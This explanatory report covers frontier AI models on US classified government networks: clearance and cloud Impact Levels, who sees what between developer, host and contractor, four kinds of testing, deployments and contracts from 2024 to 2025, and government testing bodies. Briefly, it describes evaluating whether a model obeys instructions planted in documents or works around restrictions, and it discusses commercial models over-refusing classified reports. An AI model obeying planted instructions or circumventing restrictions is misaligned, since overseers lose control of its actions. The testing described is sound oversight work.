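# Frontier AI models on classified government networks and how they are tested

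## Classified networks, frontier models and what testing means

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. They include OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. Since 2024, the US military and intelligence agencies have run some of them on classified networks, which are government networks that carry secret and top secret information and are kept separate from the public internet. Most publicly known contracts are with the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025. Anthropic says its national security customers use Claude for work including intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

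Anyone with an account can probe the commercial version of a frontier model, and many researchers do. They cannot access a model on a classified network or see its logs and mistakes. Several government bodies do test models, but they test for different things, all of which are called "testing".

### Secrets, clouds and Impact Levels

The US government classifies information by the damage its release could do to national security. Releasing secret information could cause serious damage, and releasing top secret information could cause exceptionally grave damage. Among the government's networks, NIPRNet carries the Pentagon's everyday unclassified traffic, SIPRNet carries material up to secret, and JWICS carries top secret material, mostly for intelligence work. Compartments further restrict access to top secret material. Each covers a particular source or program, and a person can enter one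 only if they need to know what is in it.

Frontier models need racks of specialised chips, so they usually run in cloud data centres. The Pentagon assigns clouds Impact Levels (IL) based on the sensitivity of the data they may hold. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's networks, defines these levels in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). The numbering has gaps because DISA merged levels 1 and 3 into neighbouring levels years ago.

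| Level | Data | Who shares the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and low-sensitivity unclassified data | Any customer of the cloud company, over the internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information, which law or policy tells agencies to protect | Government customers and sometimes commercial ones, behind strong virtual separation |
| IL5 | More sensitive controlled information, and unclassified national security systems | Federal agencies and contractors working for them, physically separate from everyone else |
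| IL6 | Classified information up to secret | The same customers, on dedicated infrastructure in a building approved for secrets |
| IL7 | The most highly classified systems | Outside DISA's guide |

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes IL7 as only "a semi-official term". For anything above secret, DISA refers readers to other policies and to the intelligence agencies' own cloud services. The detailed public rules therefore don't cover the most sensitive deployments.

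People often describe classified networks as "air-gapped". Under the official definition, reprinted in a glossary by CISA (2020), the federal cybersecurity agency, two systems have an air gap between them if they have no physical connection and data crosses only by hand, under human control. Everyday usage is looser, because agencies also use filtering devices that pass approved files between networks. Either way, somebody has to bring in the model and its replacement. No data returns to the developer unless the government arranges it, so without such an arrangement, a company that monitors its commercial service for abuse can't do the same on a classified network. By contrast, DISA's guide shows shared commercial clouds at IL4 and IL5 as reachable from the internet, even where the Pentagon has a private line to them.

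An air gap does little to stop insiders, so the government also relies on clearances. A clearance is the government's finding, after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information. Millions of people have one, and FAS's *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012* gives an official total of 4,917,751 for October 2012, contractors included. That figure is old, and it overstates how many people handle secrets because it includes people who are eligible for access but don't have it. The government's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* separates them from those "in access."

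Companies need clearances as well. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon granted it a top secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon. For cloud hosts at IL6, DISA requires staff with at least a secret clearance, including five or more who have passed the deeper investigation required for top secret work, so that someone can attend higher-level government meetings. The process favours incumbents. A host needs a cleared facility to get IL6 approval and a classified contract to get its facility cleared, so new entrants have to win a contract before they can be approved.

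### From the developer to the analyst

A commercial model passes through several hands on its way to a classified network, and each party sees something different.

The developer trains the model and hands over its weights, the billions of numbers set during training that, run on the right software, are the model. These may be the same weights it sells to everyone or a government edition, a version trained, configured or hosted separately for government users, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov. Until the handover, the developer knows more about the model than anyone else. Afterward it sees very little. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts. The same is probably true of any developer whose model runs in somebody else's closed cloud, unless its contract places some of its own cleared staff inside.

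A cloud host holds the model's weights and runs the model, so every prompt and output passes through its machines. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) reports that the host for Claude was Amazon Web Services, under a 2024 deal that also involved the defence software company Palantir. DISA expects an IL6 cloud to be an exact or close copy of the host's commercial one, but sealed off. The Pentagon owns the data its users create, the host may use that data only as the contract allows, and the Pentagon should be able to encrypt stored data with keys that it alone controls. But this encryption does not protect data in the memory of a running server, and a model ordinarily needs a readable prompt to work on. A host administrator with enough privileges could therefore in principle see prompts, and the protections against that are vetting, contract terms and audits. The host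 also keeps its own logs of access, billing, capacity and malicious activity.

A contractor's software then gives users access to the model. Claude reached classified networks through Palantir's Maven toolkit, according to Breaking Defense. The software controls which documents the model works on, usually by retrieval-augmented generation. When a user types a question, the software searches the classified reports that user may read and passes the relevant passages to the model with the question. The model answers from those passages without being trained on them. In an example German gives, an analyst who covers Iraq gets nothing about Chinese military technology, because her library contains no such reports and the model was never trained on any.

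Of the companies in the chain, the contractor is best placed to see the whole exchange of question, passages and answer. Whether a record survives depends on how the system is designed. German, whose account relies on the companies that sell these systems, reports that operators often set them to delete questions and answers when a session ends. Deletion helps secrecy but makes it harder to learn later how the model behaved.

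None of this may be used for real work until officials approve it, and for a commercial cloud DISA describes two approvals. First, a DISA official gives the cloud service a provisional authorization, which covers that specific service and not the whole company. Then an official acting for the unit that wants the system accepts the risk to the unit's information and issues an authorization to operate, the formal decision that the system is secure enough to run. Neither approval depends on reading users' prompts. Users see their own questions and answers, and their agency sees whatever it has chosen to log.

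### Four kinds of testing

Security authorization is the most settled of the four. It assesses whether a system can hold data of a given sensitivity without leaking it, losing it or letting an intruder in. An accredited outside firm checks the cloud service against a long list of controls, covering who can log in, how the host separates its customers, where the data sits and how the host responds to a breach. DISA's assessors turn the firm's report into an overall judgement of risk, and at IL6 the Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency validates the report with them. If a host wants to manage encryption keys for the Pentagon, the National Security Agency (NSA), which helps to secure government communications, evaluates the service for at least three months. The NSA prefers to test the platform directly, and accepts the vendor's word where it cannot. Evaluators need documents,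 configurations and permission to attack the system, but they do not need to ask the model any questions, so a chatbot could in principle hold an IL6 authorization even if all its answers were nonsense.

Capability evaluation measures what a model could help someone, usually an adversary, do, such as find and exploit a flaw in a power company's software or design a weapon. Testers need the model with as few safeguards as the developer will allow, because refusals hide what the model can do. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that limit what a model will do or record how people use it. For some weapons questions, testers also need colleagues who know the classified answers. They don't need the classified network or users' prompts, so they can work away from the deployment. The government's usual evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the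 Commerce Department, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. CAISI leads Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), a taskforce that the government set up in November 2024 and that includes the NSA. Developers also run their own evaluations. Results apply only to the weights tested, and a government edition with different training may well refuse less or score differently.

Behaviour evaluation tests whether a model does what its users and developers intend. Testers check, for example, whether it invents sources, whether it obeys instructions hidden in a document and, if it can act on its own with access to files and tools, whether it stops at a restriction or works around it. They need the exact version that users will get, with the same instructions, documents and tools, because small differences in any of these can change the answers. They also need prompts that resemble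 the real work, and on a classified system those prompts are likely to be classified themselves. The developer does some of this testing before handing over the model, and the cloud host and the Pentagon can do more afterwards. Within the Pentagon, the obvious candidate is the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). It buys and fields AI, so it has access and expertise, but it would also be evaluating products it chose.

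Operational testing evaluates the model, search software, screen, user and deadline together to determine whether the whole system works for real users in realistic conditions. Testers need the fielded system, the people who will use it, realistic data and an independent way to establish the right answers. The armed services' own test units generally run the trials. The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which is independent of the programs being tested, oversees the trials and reports the results. The Pentagon cut DOT&E's staff in 2025.

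The testing methods were developed for aircraft and missiles, which change slowly. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one AI model for another on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. A security authorization might remain largely valid after a swap, because the host and the software around the model stay the same, but the behavioural and operational test results apply to the old model.

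### One summarizer, four tests

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a Pentagon analyst follows one country's navy and receives several hundred reports a day, far more than she can read. A new tool finds the reports relevant to her question and has a frontier model summarize each one, with a link to the original.

The security assessors find no serious problems. The cloud is a closed IL6 enclave, the host's staff are cleared, and the tool searches only the reports this analyst may open. Her unit's authorizing official issues the authorization to operate.

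CAISI has already evaluated the model and found that it gives an attacker little more help than a search engine would. That result hardly matters here, because an attacker is unlikely to use a summarizer for cleared analysts to develop a weapon.

For the behaviour evaluation, testers run the tool on a thousand reports that experienced analysts have already summarized by hand. The model invents nothing and does not follow an instruction planted in one of the reports. In one summary out of a hundred, it omits an important caveat, such as a note that the source has been wrong before. The testers judge this acceptable because the analyst can always open the original.

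An operational trial follows. For two months, half of a group of analysts use the tool while the other half work as before on the same stream of reports. A panel scores their assessments against what the navy actually did, and the analysts with the tool do worse.

Part of the reason is how many summaries analysts read and how few they check. An analyst who reads fifty summaries a day comes across a missing caveat every other day, or ten in twenty working days. By the third week she is opening perhaps one original in ten, and at that rate she would catch only one of those ten. The testers were right that she could check the originals, but they had no way of knowing that she would stop checking most of them.

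Suppose an analyst uses an AI tool to summarize three reports that a submarine is about to leave port. The summaries agree, but all three reports come from the same agent, whose identity is in a compartment that neither she nor the tool can access. Before she had the tool, she would have phoned a colleague inside that compartment, who would have told her, without giving a reason, not to treat the reports as independent. With the tool, nothing prompts her to call. A test that compares summaries with reports would pass all three, because each summary is faithful to its report.

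To find that second fault, a tester would have to watch the analyst at work, read the tool's logs and have access to a compartment that the analyst cannot enter. It would also help if the tester had no stake in the tool's success. Very few people meet all of those conditions, and the company that built the model probably employs none of them. Each of the four tests therefore raises the question of who can run it on a classified deployment, and on what terms. Those terms include who gets the weights, the logs and the clearances, whether the supplier or the customer can refuse, and who is told the result.

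## How frontier models reached classified networks, 2024 to 2025

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned using its models for "military and warfare", which it listed with "weapons development" as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm. According to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024), OpenAI removed the phrase when it rewrote the whole policy page, and did not announce the change. It kept a ban on using its service to "develop or use weapons".

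OpenAI's spokesperson, Niko Felix, gave two reasons for the change. He said people can remember and apply a principle like "Don't harm others" more easily than a long list, and he added in a later email that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Felix would not say whether the new ban on harm covered all military use. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected that the rewrite put legality ahead of safety, since much weapons development and warfare is lawful. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the rewrite left room for OpenAI to support a military's operational systems as long as the company stayed out of weapons development, narrowly defined. OpenAI's government business grew over the next two years, roughly within the limits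 she described.

### GPT-4 behind an air gap

Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported on 7 May 2024 that Microsoft had put a model based on GPT-4 on an air-gapped cloud for US intelligence agencies. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its software. William Chappell, Microsoft's chief technology officer for strategic missions, said the work had taken 18 months and included overhauling a supercomputer in Iowa. Much of it therefore took place while OpenAI still banned use for "military and warfare", although it is debatable whether analysing intelligence counts as that.

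Chappell described the model as static, meaning it could read users' files but not learn from them, so one agency's secrets could not appear later in an answer to someone else. About 10,000 people could in theory have access. These points all concern leakage, and Chappell gave no figures for how often the model was wrong.

The service went live on 2 May, before the intelligence agencies had tested or accredited it. Officials must approve a system before anyone uses it for real work, so "live" most likely meant that the model was running on the classified network and answering questions from the people preparing it. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not respond to Manson's request for comment.

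Approval took another eight months. On 16 January 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells OpenAI's models, could operate in its top secret cloud under Intelligence Community Directive 503, the intelligence agencies' rule for managing the security risks of computer systems. The same announcement covered 25 other products. DefenseScoop reported that the service was by then offering GPT-4o, and Microsoft said that agencies would get the same capabilities as its commercial customers. The authorization seems to have covered the service as a whole, leaving Microsoft free to change the model. In early February DISA cleared the service for IL6, and by April Microsoft (2025) described it as authorized at every US classification level.

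### Claude through Palantir and Amazon

In June 2024 Anthropic offered agencies two models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, through Amazon's software marketplace for the intelligence community and through GovCloud, Amazon's separate region for government customers. The company left its public usage policy in place and wrote exceptions into its contracts with selected agencies. These agencies could use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis, such as uncovering covert influence campaigns or warning of military activity early enough for diplomacy to work. Anthropic kept its bans on designing or using weapons, on disinformation, on censorship and on malicious cyber operations. It also limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a lower level on its scale for matching precautions to how dangerous a model's abilities are.

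Outsiders can see less of Anthropic's arrangement than of OpenAI's. Anyone could read OpenAI's new wording and argue about what "harm" covers, as experts consulted by The Intercept did. Anthropic described its exceptions in general terms, but the contracts are private. Its *Usage Policy* lets the company tailor its restrictions for certain government customers. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a commentary on the terms, Anthropic may do this if it judges the contract's restrictions and safeguards adequate, and it has no mechanism for telling the public which exceptions it has granted.

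Anthropic also cited testing of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the UK government's AI Safety Institute, which had evaluated the model before its release and shared the results with its American counterpart. But Anthropic was offering the agencies two other models.

The first firm public date for Claude on a classified network is November 2024. In a joint release with Anthropic on 7 November, Palantir said that Claude 3 and 3.5 had become available earlier that month inside its AI Platform, which connects models to a customer's data and workflows. The platform ran in Palantir's own IL6 environment, on Amazon's cloud. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, called his company the first industry partner to bring Claude to classified environments. If he was right, the June marketplace listing had not yet put Claude on a classified network, though Palantir may not have counted it.

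The release's only evidence about performance is Sankar's statement that a leading American insurer had used 78 AI agents built on the platform and Claude to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. The companies reported no test on intelligence work and did not mention safety testing.

Claude became available at the top secret level two months later, on 13 January 2025, when Amazon opened Bedrock, its service for running various companies' models, in its top secret cloud. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* said that the service had authority to operate and offered an upgraded version of that model. A summary under the same title by AWS News (2025) adds that Amazon does not retain customers' content or share it with the companies that make the models, including Anthropic.

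Companies have since competed over who came first. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic, which he heads, was the first frontier AI company to deploy its models on the government's classified networks. But Microsoft's GPT-4 service was running six months before Palantir's release of Anthropic's models. Amodei's claim holds only if it is limited to companies that deploy models they developed themselves, because Microsoft, not OpenAI, deployed GPT-4. Even then, Anthropic relied on Palantir and Amazon as hosts.

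### ChatGPT Gov and a supercomputer at Los Alamos

*Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (28 January 2025) announced OpenAI's first product with a government name, a version of ChatGPT that agencies could host themselves in Microsoft's commercial or government cloud. Self-hosting was meant to help agencies meet security requirements up to IL5. The product used GPT-4o, the same model ordinary customers used, under OpenAI's ordinary usage policies. It was not for classified work, but OpenAI said it was "evaluating" an expansion to Microsoft's classified regions.

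Agencies could already use GPT-4o for top secret work through Microsoft's service, which had obtained approval twelve days earlier, but they could not use ChatGPT Gov for that work. OpenAI was mostly selling a user interface and administrative controls. It claimed no separate safety testing for the product, and the model arguably needed little, since any tests OpenAI had run on GPT-4o applied to the same weights.

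Two days later OpenAI announced a deployment that did involve secrets. *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an agreement to install o1 or a similar reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Researchers from Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories would share it. All three laboratories belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile. On the same day, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said it would move Venado to a classified network but did not give the classification level. By 28 August it had moved the machine, and it reported that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 and would be used to study plutonium aging, among other things.

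This is hard to reconcile with a ban on using OpenAI's service to develop weapons. OpenAI presented the nuclear work as reducing the risk of war and securing materials and weapons. It promised a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety consultations by its own researchers who hold clearances. No other company publicly promised in 2024 or 2025 to bring its own safety researchers into a classified deployment. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory said in these announcements how many uses OpenAI had reviewed, whether it had rejected any, or what OpenAI's researchers could see once the machine had moved.

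Los Alamos is also unusually well placed to test the model, because it runs the model on its own machine and employs weapons scientists who know the classified answers. It had already worked with OpenAI to assess o1's reasoning and whether advanced models could help someone make a biological weapon. Its August announcement covered the launch and the science but reported no evaluation of o3 on Venado.

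### Claude Gov and what a government edition changes

Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (6 June 2025) announced a set of models built only for those customers, based on their feedback. Agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using the models, and access was limited to people working in classified environments. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* reported, citing a person familiar with the product, that the models could run in top secret environments.

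Anthropic listed four improvements: fewer refusals when a model handles classified information, a better understanding of intelligence and defence documents, greater proficiency in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and better interpretation of cybersecurity data.

A commercial model is trained to decline some requests, and a cautious one can treat a report with secret markings as stolen material. A model that refuses to work with such reports is of little use to an analyst who reads almost nothing else. A developer can reduce refusals by training the model further, which changes its weights, or somebody can loosen the filters around it that block certain prompts or answers. Anthropic attributes the reduction in refusals to the models, which suggests further training, but it did not describe the method. The other three items are hard to achieve without some change to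 the model, although a good library of documents can make up for some of what a model doesn't know.

Hosting and contract terms do not change a model's weights. Moving GPT-4o into a top secret cloud changes who can reach it and where the data goes, and a contract exception for foreign intelligence analysis changes what customers may ask for, but neither changes how the model would answer a given prompt. Looser terms do create pressure to train the model differently, because a contract that allows foreign intelligence analysis is of little use if the model refuses to do it. The instructions, search tools and document libraries around a model also leave its weights unchanged, though they can change its answers.

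Outside researchers can learn something about the model inside ChatGPT Gov by testing the commercial GPT-4o. They can learn much less about Claude Gov from the commercial Claude, because Anthropic changed the traits that safety evaluators tend to measure, including refusals and cyber knowledge.

Anthropic addressed this in one clause. The Claude Gov models, it wrote, "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". For its main commercial releases the company publishes system cards, long reports on what its testers did and found. With the Claude Gov announcement it published no results and no report, and it did not name an evaluator. (The lawsuit of 2026 later put some of Claude Gov's tests and safeguards on the public record.)

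Taken at face value, Anthropic's claim implies that it tested the government models themselves and did not rely only on results from their commercial relatives. But "the same" testing could mean the same questions, the same pass marks or both. If Claude Gov complied with more requests than the commercial Claude on a standard refusal test, that could be the intended change, if the extra answers all concerned classified documents, or a side effect that had spread to requests the model should still decline. A reader would need both models' scores broken down by type of request to tell which. Using the same tests for every Claude model would also miss the new abilities. A developer has no particular reason to check in a commercial evaluation whether a model reads an intelligence report correctly, but these customers bought Claude Gov to do that.

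Amazon's next release suggests that the government edition keeps up with Anthropic's commercial models. In *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025), dated 22 November, AWS announced that Bedrock had opened in its secret cloud with a model called Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5. Judging by the name, this is the government counterpart of the commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each new counterpart again raises the question of what Anthropic tested and how.

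### Four agreements with a $200 million ceiling

The Pentagon's largest public commitment of 2025 came through the CDAO. On 16 June OpenAI (2025) grouped its government products under the name OpenAI for Government, offered custom national security models "on a limited basis", and announced a pilot with the CDAO worth up to $200 million. It said the pilot was meant to transform the Pentagon's "administrative operations", in areas such as health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defence, and that every use had to fit its usage policies. The Pentagon, as reported by The Washington Times, said it was paying for prototypes to address national security challenges "in both warfighting and enterprise domains". Both descriptions can be accurate, since cyber defence fits either, but a reader of OpenAI's announcement alone would not have expected the contract to cover warfighting.

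On 14 July CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, the most the Pentagon may spend under the agreement. The four awards together therefore committed it to at most $800 million and possibly far less. The companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own, for warfighting, intelligence and office work. The CDAO did not mention classified networks, testing or how it would judge whether a prototype worked.

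Anthropic gave more detail about its award, a two-year "other transaction agreement", which is a contract that lets the Pentagon buy prototypes outside its ordinary purchasing rules. Two of the details are relevant to evaluation. Anthropic and the Pentagon were to exchange performance data and operational feedback, which would give Anthropic some view of how its models did in use, limited to what the Pentagon chose to share. The prototypes were also to be "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning that Anthropic would train its models further on the Pentagon's own material.

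Fine-tuning of this kind gives up the main protection of retrieval because it leaves traces of the data in the weights, where a user with the right prompt might extract them. Anthropic did not say whether the data was classified. If it was, the resulting model would presumably be classified too, and outside testers would need clearances to test it. The worry persisted into 2026, when, according to German, a report of Pentagon discussions about training models on secret data drew immediate criticism.

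xAI announced its award on the same day as the CDAO, together with a suite of products it first called Grok for Government. xAI (2025), under the later name xAI for Government, offered Grok 4, the company's newest model, along with custom models for some national security customers and engineers with clearances to help install them. It wrote that models would be "soon available in classified and other restricted environments". So in July 2025 xAI had a contract and a plan, but not yet a classified product. The company published nothing about safety testing with the announcement. The timing made that conspicuous, because it had apologized only days earlier for antisemitic output from Grok, as Engadget's *xAI starts offering Grok to US government agencies* pointed out.

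### GenAI.mil

On 9 December 2025 the War Department (2025) launched GenAI.mil, a website where staff can use commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini for Government. Google Cloud (2025) put the number of potential users at 3 million civilian and military personnel. According to Lopez (2025), some employees who saw the invitation pop up on their screens wondered whether it was a cybersecurity test, but posters around the Pentagon and an email from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, reassured them. Hegseth told staff that he expected all of them to log in, learn the tool and use it every day.

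GenAI.mil is an unclassified system that users reach from the Pentagon's nonclassified network with their military identity cards. A green banner at the top of the page reminds them what they may share. Its tools are certified for controlled unclassified information at IL5. Google promised that it would never use the Pentagon's data to train its public models, and gave summarizing policy handbooks and creating compliance checklists as typical uses.

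In its launch announcement, the Pentagon cited this certification and then called the tools "secure for operational use". IL5 supports the claim that they are secure, but not that they are fit for operational use. On accuracy, the Pentagon pointed to the platform's checking of Gemini's answers against Google Search, which it said ensures reliable outputs and "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", or made-up answers. It gave no error rate with or without this feature. The site reminds users to double-check everything.

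Usage grew quickly, and German reports that more than a million people had signed on by April 2026. The platform still offered a simple chatbot for unclassified work and could not search databases of top secret files. A Pentagon official said that the department wanted AI tools at "all classification levels" but gave no timeline. xAI's Grok was due to join the platform. In *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025), dated 22 December, xAI announced that the Pentagon had chosen it for GenAI.mil at IL5. Five months after first promising a classified product, the company still said only that it "will make available" models for classified work. Fortune (2026) reported that by September 2026 service members could use specialized versions of ChatGPT and Grok on the platform, still only for unclassified work.

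### Which products could handle secrets

The products are hard to tell apart by name, and press accounts often confused them. FedScoop's *Anthropic drops Claude Gov for natsec customers* presented Claude Gov and ChatGPT Gov as competitors, though ChatGPT Gov was not available for classified work. Engadget listed models for classified environments among xAI's offerings, although xAI had said they were coming "soon". Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* described Claude Gov by its "High" authorization from FedRAMP, the federal program that approves cloud services. FedRAMP High is a demanding standard, but it covers unclassified data. Anthropic's announcement of FedRAMP High approval was for ordinary Claude models on Bedrock and for "unclassified government workloads". The Gizmodo article attributes its description to an Anthropic representative, so the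 mix-up may have started with the company.

The following account of the situation at the end of 2025 is based on statements by suppliers and agencies, and on press reports where those statements leave gaps.

| Product | Model | Highest clearance by December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service | GPT-4o, after an initial GPT-4 | Top secret, from January 2025 |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Top secret, from January 2025 |
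| Claude Gov | Claude, with changes for national security work | Top secret, according to Nextgov/FCW's source |
| Claude in Palantir's AI Platform | Claude 3 and 3.5 | Secret (IL6), from November 2024 |
| OpenAI's models on Venado | o3 | Classified, level not stated |
| ChatGPT Gov | GPT-4o | Unclassified, up to IL5 |
| Gemini for Government on GenAI.mil | Gemini | Unclassified, IL5 |
| xAI for Government | Grok 4 | Unclassified; IL5 access announced, classified versions promised |

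Only two developers' frontier models appear in the classified rows, and OpenAI's arrived through Microsoft and a national laboratory. The choice was narrower on the Pentagon's own classified networks, where German describes Claude as among the only large language models approved before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. The department had promised money to four companies but depended heavily on Anthropic for secret work, and Anthropic's contracts still limited what the Pentagon could do with Claude.

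## The first government testing arrangements, 2024 to early 2025

While frontier models were moving onto classified networks, the US AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department, was arranging to test them. The Biden administration had created the institute after the president's October 2023 executive order on AI and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and standards. NIST does not regulate AI companies, so the institute needed a company's consent to test an unreleased model.

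### Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

Two companies each agreed to a memorandum of understanding with the U.S. AI Safety Institute on 29 August 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements would give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to measure a model's capabilities and risks, and how to reduce the risks. The institute planned to work closely with the UK's AI Safety Institute to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

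*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memorandums as not legally binding. Either company could therefore have delayed or ended access without breaching a contract. NIST announced no minimum testing period and did not say whether testers would get versions of the models with reduced safeguards. Testing time and access to such versions both affect how much a tester can find.

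As NIST described them, the agreements tied access to a model's public release. Government editions are never publicly released, so it is unclear whether the agreements covered them. This mattered little in practice in August 2024, ten months before Anthropic announced Claude Gov.

### Which agency was to test for which danger

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), dated 24 October 2024, divided the testing among agencies by type of danger and by classification. The table lists the main assignments, with deadlines calculated from the memorandum's date.

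| Danger | Agency in charge | Kind of test | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, models that act maliciously on their own | AI Safety Institute | Unclassified, before release | At least two models by 22 April 2025 |
| Cyberattack | NSA, through its AI Security Center | Classified | Ability to test by 21 February 2025 |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Energy Department, through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Classified and unclassified | Ability to test by 21 February 2025, first evaluation by 22 April |
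| Chemical and biological weapons | Energy Department, Homeland Security and the institute | Classified | Plan by 22 May 2025, pilot project by 21 July |

Developers took part voluntarily throughout. The institute was to be their main point of contact with the government, and other agencies were to send it their results within 30 days, as far as classification rules allowed.

Because the correct answers to some weapons questions are secret, the Energy Department was to build facilities where testers could use "restricted data", the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. It was to finish its first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model. Where appropriate, it was also to test a fine-tuned version, since further training can bring out abilities that the standard version doesn't show. The plan for classified chemical and biological tests had to include safeguards so that nobody would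 mistake the tests for weapons development.

Biden directed agencies, rather than the institute, to evaluate the AI systems they were considering for national security use, following a separate framework. The framework had to require adequate testing, human oversight and continued monitoring for "high-impact" uses, in which an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision that carries significant risk. Agencies would keep a yearly inventory of these uses, and could grant waivers for critical operations.

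All the deadlines in the table fell after Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, writes that Trump soon signed an order telling officials to end his predecessor's measures for regulating advanced AI. The main NSM-25 reports were to go to the president, so outsiders cannot easily tell which deadlines the agencies met.

NSM-25 formally remained in force until June 2026, when Trump rescinded it in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum assigns the writing of standard test methods to the Pentagon, acting through the NSA, and to the Director of National Intelligence. It assigns nothing to the Commerce Department. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accused NSM-25 of imposing "ideological mandates" and of fostering dependence on single vendors. The Pentagon had come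 to rely on one company for secret work, but in NSM-25 Biden had asked officials for purchasing rules that would let inexperienced companies compete and give the government a wide range of AI systems.

### TRAINS

On 20 November 2024, four weeks after Biden signed NSM-25, the institute announced the TRAINS taskforce. The institute chairs it, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its founding members. The Pentagon's members include the CDAO and the NSA, and Homeland Security's include CISA. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) contributes knowledge of biology. The Energy Department joined with ten of its laboratories, which the department's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists as Argonne, Brookhaven, Idaho, Lawrence Berkeley, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest, Sandia and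 Savannah River.

The taskforce was to coordinate research and testing in radiological and nuclear security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Members would develop evaluation methods and benchmarks together, assess risks jointly and run red-teaming exercises, in which experts try to make a system fail or misbehave.

Several of these members also use or buy the models. The CDAO later signed the Pentagon's agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share the classified supercomputer that runs OpenAI's o3. In principle, this overlap lets a warning from a test reach the people who run the deployment. It also means that TRAINS is not independent of the agencies whose systems an outsider might want it to examine.

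The taskforce has a weak legal basis. NIST said the taskforce put into practice the government-wide approach that Biden had ordered in NSM-25. The memorandum's public instructions on testing do not set up a taskforce, although it also has a classified annex. NIST's announcement mentions no power to demand a model, inspect a classified deployment or delay a release. The institute depended on Biden's executive order. MeriTalk reported that Congress was working to write the institute into law, and that the institute could be at risk if the incoming administration scrapped the order. Trump revoked the order, but the institute, now CAISI, and the taskforce both survived. According to NIST, TRAINS had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026.

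Jessica Baweja, a taskforce member and research psychologist at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, told the laboratory's news service that the taskforce let experts evaluate models before deployment (PNNL, 2024). She said they could help work out what risks a model posed to the public and whether people could use it for harmful activities.

Little of this work is public. The clearest evidence of it from the first months is the institute's test of OpenAI's o1, which drew on experts from the NSA, CISA, NIH and Homeland Security. But NIST did not credit the taskforce, and OpenAI released o1 only fifteen days after NIST announced TRAINS, so some of that cooperation may have already been under way. The published tests from this period covered models that anyone could soon use, and no known test by TRAINS or the institute covered a government edition.

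### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The US and UK institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, and o1 before OpenAI released it on 5 December. Each institute ran its own tests during a short period of access, and they gave the developer their initial findings before the release. They compared each new model with several already on sale to see how much more it could give a malicious user.

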